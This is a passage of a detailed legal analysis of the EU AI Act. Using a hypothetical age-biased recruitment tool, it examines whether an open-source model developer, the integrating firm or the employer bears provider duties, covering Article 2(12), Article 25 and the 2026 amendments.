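# Who is the accountable provider when open-source AI enters a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

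## What the Act says about open-source AI and about providers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a short list of practices. "High-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must meet detailed safety and documentation requirements. Chatbots and generators of synthetic media are subject to disclosure rules, and most other systems face almost no requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. For high-risk systems, most of the obligations fall on one party, the "provider".

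Open-source software fits poorly into this scheme because EU product law assumes a manufacturer who supplies a finished product and is responsible for it. An open-source AI developer publishes code or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download, alter and build on, usually for free and often without knowing who the users are. The Act's exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk systems, so someone has to be the provider of those.

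Suppose a developer, D, publishes an open language model. A software firm, I, downloads it and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer, E, uses the tool to decide whom to interview, and the tool marks down applicants over fifty. Commentators disagree about whether it was D's, I's or E's job to test for that.

### Models, components and systems

D and I have made legally different things. Article 3(1) of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 97 describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". (Recitals are numbered explanations before the articles that guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves.) A model becomes a system once someone adds further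 parts, such as a user interface. "Component" is a looser term, which Article 3 does not define in general and recital 103 uses for the software and data of a system, including models, tools, services and processes.

D has published a model, which is also a component of whatever other people build from it, and I has built a system. If D had added a chat window to the model and published them together, D would have released a system too. The difference matters because the high-risk rules apply to systems. D's duties for the model alone, if any, fall under Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models and sets lighter duties for open releases. Recital 104 provides for relief from the transparency requirements when a developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Models with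 "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, get no such relief.

### Who is a provider and who is a deployer

Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and who places it on the market, or puts the system into service, "under its own name or trademark". It does not matter whether the provider charges for it.

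"Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Because of the word "commercial", a student's weekend upload may never count, while a company's free release to win customers for its cloud service very probably does. "Putting into service" does not require a commercial activity. It means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the deployer for first use or for one's own use. If E wrote its own ranking tool and never showed it to another firm, E would still be putting it into service.

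The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two identical pieces of software can therefore fall into different risk classes if their providers specify different uses.

A deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. E is a deployer.

I's tool is clearly a high-risk system. The page for the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out Article 6's two routes into the category. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product legislation in Annex I requires a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives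 CV-sorting software as its example.

The provider's largest duty, listed first in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, is to ensure that the system meets the requirements of Section 2. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* also lists a quality management system, a conformity assessment before release, an EU declaration of conformity, the CE mark, registration, and corrective action when something goes wrong.

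Article 26 requires much less of a deployer. E must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. As an employer, E must also tell its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell applicants if it uses one to help make decisions about them. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is mainly for public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers, so an ordinary private employer does not have to carry one out.

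Article 99(4) sets the same maximum fine for providers and deployers, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). As a deployer, E can incur that fine in far fewer ways than a provider can.

### Article 2(12), condition by condition

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions. Only the one in Article 2(12) exempts systems from the whole Act; the other three lift particular duties. Article 2(12) takes AI systems with "free and open-source licences" out of the Regulation, except those that someone places on the market or puts into service "as high-risk AI systems" and those that fall "under Article 5 or 50".

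The provision covers AI *systems*, so D's bare model falls outside it. The high-risk rules do not apply to D's model, whatever its licence, because it is not a system.

*Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) argues that the Act does not precisely define an open-source AI system and so rewards "openish" ones. Recital 102 does describe the freedoms that an open-source licence should give, but how many restrictions the recital allows is a separate dispute.

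The exception applies only if someone has placed the system on the market or put it into service. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, treats this condition as an "additional dependency" for high-risk systems but not for prohibited ones, which she takes to fall under the Act regardless of licence. Grammatically, however, the condition applies to the whole exception, including prohibited systems.

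The system has to be placed on the market "as" a high-risk system, and most of the argument about D depends on whether "as" refers to how the publisher presents the system or to what others do with it. The word is clear for I, which would be placing a high-risk system on the market as such if it put its ranking tool on a public repository under an open licence and offered it to recruiters in the course of its business. The licence would not exempt it.

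The last condition concerns the prohibitions in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people, so if D places its model on the market with a chat window, the package loses the exemption even if no recruiter is involved.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concluded that the open-source exemption has "little practical effect", and for systems that seems about right. The exemption excludes prohibited systems, high-risk systems and systems subject to transparency duties, and the Act imposes hardly anything on the rest anyway, apart from a duty in Article 4 to support the AI literacy of staff.

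### How the wording came about

The exemption for open-source AI was added late in the legislative process. The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the member states agreed their position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Neither text exempted open-source AI, so under either one a developer who placed an open-source high-risk system on the market would have been a provider like any other.

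Parliament added an exemption for open-source AI in its amendments of 14 June 2023, as Article 2(5e). The exemption covered "AI components provided under free and open-source licences", except to the extent that a provider placed them on the market or put them into service "as part of a high-risk AI system" or of a system subject to the prohibitions or the transparency rules. It did not apply to foundation models, then the term for large general-purpose models.

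Negotiators reached a political agreement in talks from 6 to 8 December 2023 and edited the text in January 2024. The final version replaces "AI components" with "AI systems" and "as part of" with "as".

The change of noun narrowed the exemption. Under Parliament's draft, the developer of an open-source data-cleaning library could have relied directly on Article 2(5e). Under the final text, the developer has to rely instead on Article 25(4) and recital 89, which spare the publishers of open tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models" from certain duties towards the firms that build on them. Recital 103 still refers to the exceptions for "free and open-source AI components", a phrase that looks like a remnant of the earlier draft.

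The change of preposition is harder to assess. Under Parliament's text, a component lost its exemption to the extent that a provider shipped it inside a high-risk system. This could mean that the component's author lost the exemption because of what strangers built with it. The words "to the extent" and "by a provider" favour a narrower reading, in which the firm that shipped the system could not claim the exemption for the open-source parts of its product. The final text drops incorporation as the test, so Article 2(12) now attaches no consequence to D merely because I has built D's model into something. But it also drops the phrase "by a provider", and so no longer identifies who must do the placing.

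The two versions lead to similar results for D's language model. Parliament's draft expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption, while the exemption in the final text does not cover models, which are dealt with in Chapter V.

The Council Presidency's note of 26 January 2024 summarised the compromise for the member states' representatives under fourteen headings. The summary does not mention open source under any of them, so it does not show why the negotiators changed the wording or what they intended for D.

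### The 2026 amendment and the dates in force

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Its main effect on high-risk systems is to delay the rules that govern them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as I's ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The main reasons, given in Recital 40, are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are still mostly not ready. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines for the standards and only one published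 standard, on quality management.

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) has applied since 2 February 2025, along with the rest of Chapter I. The prohibitions in Article 5 also apply already, and the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Both sets of rules cover open-source systems too. The duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems do not apply yet. A provider that lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may keep supplying it without meeting the high-risk requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

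Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) or to the definitions of provider, deployer, placing on the market, putting into service and intended purpose. In Article 3, the legislators only tightened the definition of "safety component" and added definitions for smaller companies. Recital 12 of the amending act mentions open-source releases in connection with the new ban on "nudification" tools, so the legislators had not overlooked open source.

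Article 25, which allocates duties along the supply chain, did change, though not in paragraph 1, which covers how another party can become the provider of a high-risk system. When that happens, paragraph 2 still provides that the initial provider stops being the system's provider and must cooperate with the new one. The new version specifies that this cooperation includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An initial provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk is exempt from this duty to cooperate.

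Paragraph 4 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and it now expressly names suppliers of AI models. It still exempts publishers of open-source tools and components, but not publishers of general-purpose models, so read literally, it applies to D. Breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 can now be fined under Article 99(4).

### The draft guidelines on high-risk classification

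On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. They were still a draft on 30 July, the date of *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

The Commission's draft removes most of the remaining doubt about I. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, for instance if they only perform a preparatory task. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission would not count a specific recommendation or evaluation as preparatory. It gives the example of a high-risk tool that matches and ranks candidates and whose scores are the main input to the decision.

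The Commission's draft guidelines, which would not bind the courts, also address systems with many uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them, and the system would be high-risk. Mayer Brown's summary mentions no special treatment for open-source systems on this point. D's bare model is still not a system. But if D places the version with the chat window on the market as an assistant for any task, its intended purpose would include ranking job applicants under the draft. D could avoid that by clearly excluding recruitment and the other high-risk uses in its documentation.

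## The case for holding the company that builds the high-risk system responsible

Firm I is a provider in its own right, whatever D writes in its documentation. Firm I built the ranking tool, sells it under its own name and markets it for recruitment, which satisfies every element of the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The definition sets no condition on where a system's parts came from or what licence they carry.

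I does not take over the provider's role from D either. Article 25(1) transfers a provider's duties only when an AI system is already on the market or in service, for instance when a firm puts its name on someone else's high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. D published only a model, so no system existed until I built one.

The Act's term for a firm like I is "downstream provider". Article 3(68) describes the integrated model as either the firm's own or one that another entity provides "based on contractual relations". Firm I downloaded D's weights for free and may never have communicated with D, so a lawyer could argue that there is no contract and that the definition doesn't apply. Even then, firm I would still be a provider under Article 3(3). It would at most lose rights reserved for downstream providers, such as the right in Article 89(2) to complain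 to the AI Office about a model's provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also distinguish the provider of a model from the provider of a system that uses it. The model's developer is the provider of the model and has the duties in Chapter V. The firm that integrates the model and markets the result "may be the provider of the system", with the duties that apply to systems. The firm would have both sets of duties in one situation, where the developer first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, but the firm built it into a product for the EU market anyway. The developer could hardly rule out EU use under an open licence, because the guidelines allow such a licence very few restrictions on use.

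The provider's duties also suit the company that builds the recruitment tool better than the model's developer. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the intended purpose also matters for judging whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. The company can take a batch of CVs, change only the dates of birth and see whether the rankings fall. The developer would first have to invent a recruitment tool to run the same test. Finding the cause of a bias is harder for the company, because it did not train the model, but it can detect the bias and keep the tool off the market.

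### Engler's argument and the replies to it

Alex Engler, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the policy case early, in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He criticized a draft from the Council, which represents the member states. The draft would have made developers of general-purpose AI, including open-source developers, meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

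The Council's draft had two exemptions that might have helped open-source developers, but Engler thought both were inadequate. One covered models used only for research and development, but open-source developers mostly want people to use what they build. The other covered developers who banned misuse of their models and prevented it, which they can't do once they have published the weights.

Engler preferred the Commission's original approach, which he summarised as "exempting open-source AI until it is used for a high-risk application", such as hiring. He argued that rules on releasing models would leave AI development to the few companies that could afford to comply, and would deprive outside researchers of models they could examine for bias. He also feared that a company whose product had caused a disaster would sue the open-source developers whose work it had used. This fear was speculative,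 and he cited no such lawsuit.

The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open-Source AI Regulation* (2023) reached the same conclusion a year later, and reported that more than 50,000 organisations were using open models from Hugging Face. An open model's developer cannot know what all its users are building, whereas a company that builds a high-risk system with the model has only its own product to assess.

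Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed with Engler on Twitter, in an exchange covered by VentureBeat's *EU AI Act's possible open-source regulation sparks Twitter debate*. She said she was not a lawyer and had not studied the Act. Her main objection was that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She considered a ban on commercial products built on poorly documented models, which would leave liability with the companies selling them. But such a ban would not stop private individuals from downloading a model and flooding websites with toxic content.

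Engler answered that the Act should exempt open-sourcing a model but still apply to any dangerous use of it. He accepted that the Act would do little about malicious individuals, but doubted that requirements on developers would do more, since people can still use a well-built model to cause harm.

Bender was right about training data, and the final Act requires even open-source developers to publish a summary of what they trained the model on. Her point about malicious individuals doesn't apply to company I, which sells a product under its own name. Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, reports another objection, that no one can easily take responsibility for the misuse of open-source AI. That doesn't apply here either, because someone in the recruitment example plainly can.

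In April 2023, a group of researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, raised a broader objection in a brief, which the institute summarises in *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*. The researchers argued that firms like I cannot effectively mitigate risks that arise when a model is first developed, and that a standard disclaimer should not release the original developer from responsibility. They were thinking mainly of large companies, and Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out that the brief does not discuss open source separately.

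Some people were on both sides of this argument, or between them. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face was among the leaders of the AI Now brief. Three months later, Hugging Face signed a paper asking for relief for open-source developers. Mozilla (2022) had already argued for sharing responsibility along the supply chain, but warned that placing the full compliance burden on open-source publishers could stifle safety research. Supporting duties for model developers in general is consistent with wanting lighter ones for volunteers.

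### What the open-source coalition asked for in 2023

Hugging Face signed EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, as did GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION, Open Future and EleutherAI itself, a research group that began as a volunteer project. They published the paper in July 2023, before the final negotiations, and made five requests. GitHub and Hugging Face had a direct interest, since both run the kind of public repository that the paper was meant to protect.

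The signatories did not ask for open-source AI to escape regulation. Creative Commons (2023) wrote that open development should not make the use of AI "fully exempt". GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* described the worry that upstream projects would be regulated "as if they are commercial products".

They asked the legislators to state that developing open-source components together and publishing them in a repository does not count as placing them on the market. They also asked that publication not trigger the Act's duties between suppliers. Under their proposal, a manufacturer that used an open component would have to make the final product compliant, and the component's developers would not have to help.

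The signatories' best arguments were practical. Parliament's draft would have required developers of foundation models to set up a quality management system. The signatories objected that such a system normally needs a final product to set the standard, and staff who know the law. The draft would also have required developers to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept the files. Company I sells recruitment software, so it has a product and can be expected to have staff and an address where the files can be kept.

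The final Act gave the coalition only part of what it wanted on the supply chain. The exemption from written supplier agreements does not cover general-purpose models, and the Act does not explicitly distinguish uploading a component from placing it on the market. Recital 103 makes only the narrower point that making components available through open repositories is not in itself monetisation. For general-purpose models, the European Commission went against the coalition's request in its 2025 guidelines, which give the first upload to a public hub as an example of placing a model on the market.

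The other four requests fared better:

- The coalition wanted a definition of "AI component", and got only the description in recital 103.
- It wanted an AI Office to coordinate enforcement, and got one, inside the Commission.
- It wanted room for limited testing in real-world conditions. The Act allows such testing without treating it as a market release, but only under the conditions in Articles 57 and 60.
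- It wanted tiered duties for foundation models, and Chapter V has two tiers, with the heavier duties reserved for models with systemic risk.

The Act's tiers are in one respect more lenient than the coalition's proposal. The signatories would have accepted technical documentation and risk assessment as baseline duties for every foundation model on the market, but the Act requires neither for an open model without systemic risk. The comparison is inexact because the signatories would not have counted merely uploading a model as putting it on the market.

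### What open-source organisations make of the adopted text

The organisations that have published guidance on the final Act agree about I and differ about how exposed D is.

Writing for Linux Foundation Europe in April 2025, Cailean Osborne warned developers that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". He wrote that the procedures for high-risk systems go far beyond normal open-source practice, and that developers must find out whether their system is high-risk. If it is, the exemption does not apply, he wrote. He did not discuss whether a free release might fall outside "commercial activity" and so might never count as placing the system on the market.

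Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) calls the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question", though it discusses them for models and not for high-risk systems. It cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, under which occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are in principle not commercial. It also suggests that sharing a model on a platform under an open licence, without making money from it, may not be commercial either. This reading is reasonable, at least for hobbyists.

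The industry body OpenUK published a guest article, *An AI Act update* (Hartnett, 2024), that is closer to Hugging Face's position because Hartnett sees an extra condition for high-risk systems. OpenUK's own recorded views mostly predate the Act's adoption. ITPro's *Wikipedia co-founder warns that the USA could run away with AI development* reports that OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, agreed with Jimmy Wales that the EU's approach risked leaving Europe behind. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a less clear position on the adopted AI Act. In April 2023 it signed a letter warning of a "chilling effect" on open-source software, but the letter was about the Cyber Resilience Act (ITPro, *What's the EU's problem with open source?*).

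The French open-source consultancy inno3 gives the clearest statement that the company that builds the high-risk system is responsible. In *Open Source and AI*, it argues that if someone builds an open image-classification model into a medical diagnostic device, the duties fall on the provider of the finished system. The article's next sentence confuses the point by calling the responsible party the "deployer who integrates the component". Under the Act, the deployer is the party that uses the system, not the company that builds it.

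### Where model hubs stand

D would probably publish its model on a hub such as Hugging Face, and I would download it from there. Hosting the model does not by itself make the hub its provider, because the hub did not develop or commission the model and offers it under D's name. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a party that develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to a repository hosted by another party is the model's provider. The guidelines are not binding and concern models, but the Act's definition of a provider has the same elements for systems.

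A hub could still be a "distributor", which Article 3(7) defines as someone other than the provider or importer who makes an AI *system* available on the EU market. That definition excludes D's bare weights but might include some of the working applications that people upload. Hugging Face had about 50,000 such applications in mid-2023, by EleutherAI's count. If one of them were a high-risk recruitment tool that the hub supplied in the course of its business, the hub might have to check that the provider had met the formal requirements. Parliament's draft contained a recital saying that hosting open components does not count as making them available on the market, but without that recital the question remains open.

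The hub's own services can change the answer more decisively:

- If the hub builds a CV-screening service on D's model and sells it under its own brand, it is in the same position as I.
- If it rents out servers on which customers run D's model, it has still not developed the model, and D has already placed it on the market. The hub is probably not a provider.
- If it retrains the model heavily enough, it can become the provider of the modified version.
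- If it coordinates a joint project to train a new model, it may well be the provider, because the Commission usually gives that role to the coordinator. Hugging Face organised the project behind BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with hundreds of contributors, so this could happen.

A developer that also runs the hub loses the open-source relief in Chapter V if it offers its model only on that hub and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Offering optional paid support alongside a free download does not forfeit the relief.

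### The comparison with two other EU laws

Supporters of holding the integrator responsible often cite EU law on ordinary software. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements and places the main duties on the manufacturer. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they build in, including open-source components that nobody supplied commercially. Under Recital 18, supplying open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise should not count as a commercial activity.

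The Cyber Resilience Act also has a category that the AI Act lacks, the "open-source software steward". Stewards are organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, this support includes hosting source code and running collaborative development platforms, and the definition is broad enough to cover the Linux, Apache and Eclipse foundations. Stewards cannot be fined, but they must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report exploited vulnerabilities.

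The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main obligations follow on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The AI Act's rules for recruitment systems take effect nine days earlier. The Commission's guidance, adopted in July 2026, generally leaves freely available open-source software outside the Cyber Resilience Act unless it is part of a commercial activity, as Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports.

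The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the software's author cannot.

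Both laws support the general idea that the company selling the product should be responsible for what is inside it. They are weaker guides to D's position under the AI Act, because D has duties for its model under Chapter V even if I is fully responsible for the ranking tool, and because the AI Act has no counterpart to the sentence in recital 18 about unmonetised software. Hugging Face can argue for reading the AI Act in a similar way, but the Commission's example of the hub upload counts against that reading.

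The directive would also do little for the applicants in the example. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Recital 24 says that discrimination alone does not create liability under the directive. An applicant over fifty who was denied an interview because of I's tool would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against age discrimination in employment.

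The most serious difference is that a manufacturer that finds a flaw in open-source code can read the code and repair it, but cannot read model weights in the same way. The 2023 coalition acknowledged that source code is usually enough to explain how traditional software behaves, whereas understanding an AI system also requires knowing how its developers trained it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, and that users can easily strip out safeguards. For those reasons, it warns against applying open-source software policy to AI models. The company that builds the high-risk system remains its provider, even though it has to answer for a component that it can test but cannot fully inspect.

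## The case for leaving duties with the original open-source developer

Suppose that, beyond publishing a language model, D builds a finished system for ranking job applicants, publishes it under an open licence and recommends it to recruiters in the documentation. D has then specified a purpose that Annex III lists as high-risk. If D released the system in the course of its business, it has placed a high-risk system on the market and is the provider, with all the duties in Article 16, even though the licence is open.

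A hobbyist in D's place would not have placed the system on the market, because that requires a commercial activity, but might still have put it into service, which has no such requirement. The definition of putting into service does require the system to be supplied "directly", and it is unclear whether leaving a file on a public server for an employer to download counts as direct supply.

### Two readings of Article 2(12)

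D's position is harder to judge when the high-risk use is someone else's idea. Say D publishes an open tool that sorts documents by how closely they match a description, and the documentation says the tool is for archivists. E downloads it and sorts CVs. (The tool has no chat window, because Article 50 would then remove the exemption anyway.)

Under an "offer reading" of Article 2(12), the original developer, D, keeps the open-source exemption because it never offered the tool as a high-risk system. Under a "use reading", D lost the exemption when E started using the tool to sort CVs, whatever D had intended.

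The best support for the use reading is that Article 2(12) does not specify whose act ends the exemption. It ends for systems "placed on the market or put into service as high-risk AI systems", and an employer can put a system into service for its own use. E has arguably done that with the same tool that D released.

The definition of intended purpose favours the offer reading. Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose. D specified archives in its documentation, and E's decision to sort CVs does not change that. Article 25(1) also makes a person who gives a system a new high-risk purpose its provider, which would be odd if the new purpose had already made D responsible.

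Timing also supports the offer reading. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before placing a high-risk system on the market. Under the use reading, something E did three years after release could mean that D should have completed an assessment before release. The requirement of commercial activity also concerns the supplier's own circumstances, so E's use of the tool cannot make a hobbyist's upload commercial.

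Even if the use reading is right about the exemption, losing the exemption only brings the tool within the Act and doesn't make D responsible. The duties in Article 16 fall on the provider of a high-risk system, and the tool was not a high-risk system when D supplied it. The use reading is right about E, which cannot rely on D's open licence when it uses the tool for recruitment.

Kazeeva quotes Article 2(12) but does not choose between the readings. The consultancy inno3 says the duties fall on the provider of the finished system, which fits the offer reading. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, comes closer to the use reading, since he writes that a foundation model is not high-risk until someone deploys it in a high-risk domain. But he assigns the resulting duties to the integrator or deployer. None of the three argues that a stranger's use, by itself, makes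 the original developer the provider of a high-risk system.

D's own documentation may matter more than what E does. If D had described its tool as suitable for sorting any kind of document, recruitment could count among its intended purposes under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, and D could lose the exemption even under the offer reading. The draft does not settle what D would then have to do. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on the obligations is to follow.

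### Which licences qualify

Article 2(12) does not define a free and open-source licence, but Recital 102 describes one as letting people share the software openly and freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The licence may require users to credit the original provider and keep the same or comparable terms. Under Recital 103, components that the developer sells or otherwise monetises do not qualify for the open-source exemption.

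Under Recital 103, a release that the developer monetises does not qualify for the exemption. A release outside any commercial activity mostly does not need it, because such a release is not a placing on the market. The exemption therefore matters mainly to developers who give software away for business reasons.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain the licence test in more detail, though only for general-purpose models under Articles 53(2) and 54(6). A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. It should allow use without restrictions other than those on attribution and onward distribution, but the guidelines also accept proportionate, non-discriminatory safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety,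 security or fundamental rights.

These two passages are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to D. Hiring affects fundamental rights, so a clause forbidding use in recruitment tools that have not passed a conformity assessment might count as an acceptable safety term. A ban on all recruitment use looks less proportionate. If the system is finished, D can more simply exclude recruitment from the intended purpose in the documentation and leave the licence unchanged.

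On monetisation, the Commission would deny the relief to a developer that offers free academic use but charges companies, or that makes users buy support to get access. It would also deny the relief to a developer that requires users to provide personal data for access, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. A developer may sell a premium version with advanced features as long as the open model stays free to use. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

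Kazeeva criticises the Act for leaving all this to inference. She points out that Recital 102 can be read as requiring developers to meet only one of two tests, one about what the developer publishes and one about what the licence allows, whereas Articles 53(2) and 54(6) require both. She also compares the Act with the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires the complete code used to train and run the system and detailed information about the training data. The Act requires neither, but it bars monetisation, which the Initiative allows. Kazeeva recommends writing the Initiative's definition into the Act.

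Her criticism is stronger for systems than for models, because the Commission's guidelines now fill some of the gaps for models but do not cover systems under Article 2(12). For instance, they list the minimum usage information that a model's developer must publish. Adopting the Initiative's definition would also have a disadvantage for D, because it requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, which seems to rule out the safety terms that the Commission accepts.

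If D's model failed the licence test, D would still not be the provider of firm I's ranking tool. But D would lose the exemption for open models, so it would have to write technical documentation and give information to firms that build on its model. Firm I would then be better informed than if D's licence had passed.

### What the integrator cannot find out alone

The best argument for leaving duties with the original developer is that the integrator may lack the information to prove what Article 10 requires. The provider of a high-risk system that relies on a trained model must show that the training, validation and testing data were relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. It must also keep records of how the datasets were put together and of the results of bias tests. But the original developer chose the data for the language model, and the integrator may have seen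 none of it. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 covers only the testing data. The integrator could argue that this lighter rule applies because it trained nothing itself, but its tool still depends on a model that somebody trained.

Article 15 raises a similar problem because it requires I to show that the tool is accurate, robust against errors and secure against attack. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists helpful information that a supplier may know, including what makes performance deteriorate, how performance varies between contexts, and which vulnerabilities the supplier has found. Some of these facts may emerge only after I has sold the tool. If another firm discovers a serious fault in D's model, D may hear about it and I may not.

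Schnurr cites several observers who concluded that providers in complex supply chains cannot fully comply on their own. One is Alex Engler, in a 2022 paper with Andrea Renda. Engler also argued for leaving open-source releases unregulated until someone uses them for a high-risk purpose, which is compatible with that conclusion if D's duty is only to inform. Schnurr also draws on *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* by Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) for the idea that participants have a limited "accountability horizon" and may not know the whole chain they belong to. D may never have heard of I, and E may not know that I's tool contains D's model.

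Teichmann proposes allocating duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who is capable of acting. For the ranking tool, these criteria support giving duties to different parties. D controlled the training and is better placed to change the model, while I knows what the tool is for, so it can foresee discrimination in hiring, and it earns money from the sale. Teichmann suggests that a small company that fine-tunes an open model might reasonably document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while fundamental improvements remain the original provider's job.

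Teichmann, however, favours the developer on open releases. He argues that once the weights are public, the developer has lost control over how people use them, and the burden shifts to whoever takes the model and deploys it. He cites Recital 102 for this, but the recital's reasons are innovation and transparency, not loss of control. D cannot stop I from building a recruitment tool, which is a good reason not to hold D responsible for I's product. But D still knows what it trained the model on, so its loss of control is a poor reason to excuse it from describing that data.

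### Article 25(4), step by step

The Act deals with this problem in Article 25(4), which works as follows:

1. It applies to the provider of a high-risk system and to any third party that supplies a system, tool, service, component, model or process used in it. For the ranking tool, that means I and D.
2. The two must make a written agreement.
3. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.
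4. Suppliers of open-source tools, services, processes and components are excused, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements between developers and integrators. Schnurr reads the third step as both imposing and limiting the developer's duty to share information. An integrator could ask the developer for its bias test results because Article 10 requires records of such tests. The developer could refuse a request unrelated to a specific obligation of the integrator. Under Recital 88, suppliers also need not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets.

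Recital 89 only partly explains the fourth step. It repeats the exemption for open components and encourages their developers to publish model cards and data sheets instead. A model card is a short document describing a model's training data, intended uses, performance and known weaknesses. The recital doesn't explain why general-purpose models are different. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a likely reason. They give providers of these models a particular responsibility because so many other products depend on them.

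The exception can treat suppliers differently even when their components matter equally to the finished product. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Suppose I adds an open model that only transcribes recorded interviews. If that model systematically mishears older applicants, it could distort the ranking as badly as D's model could. D would still have to make an agreement with I, but the transcription model's publisher would not.

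### The conflict with Article 53(2)

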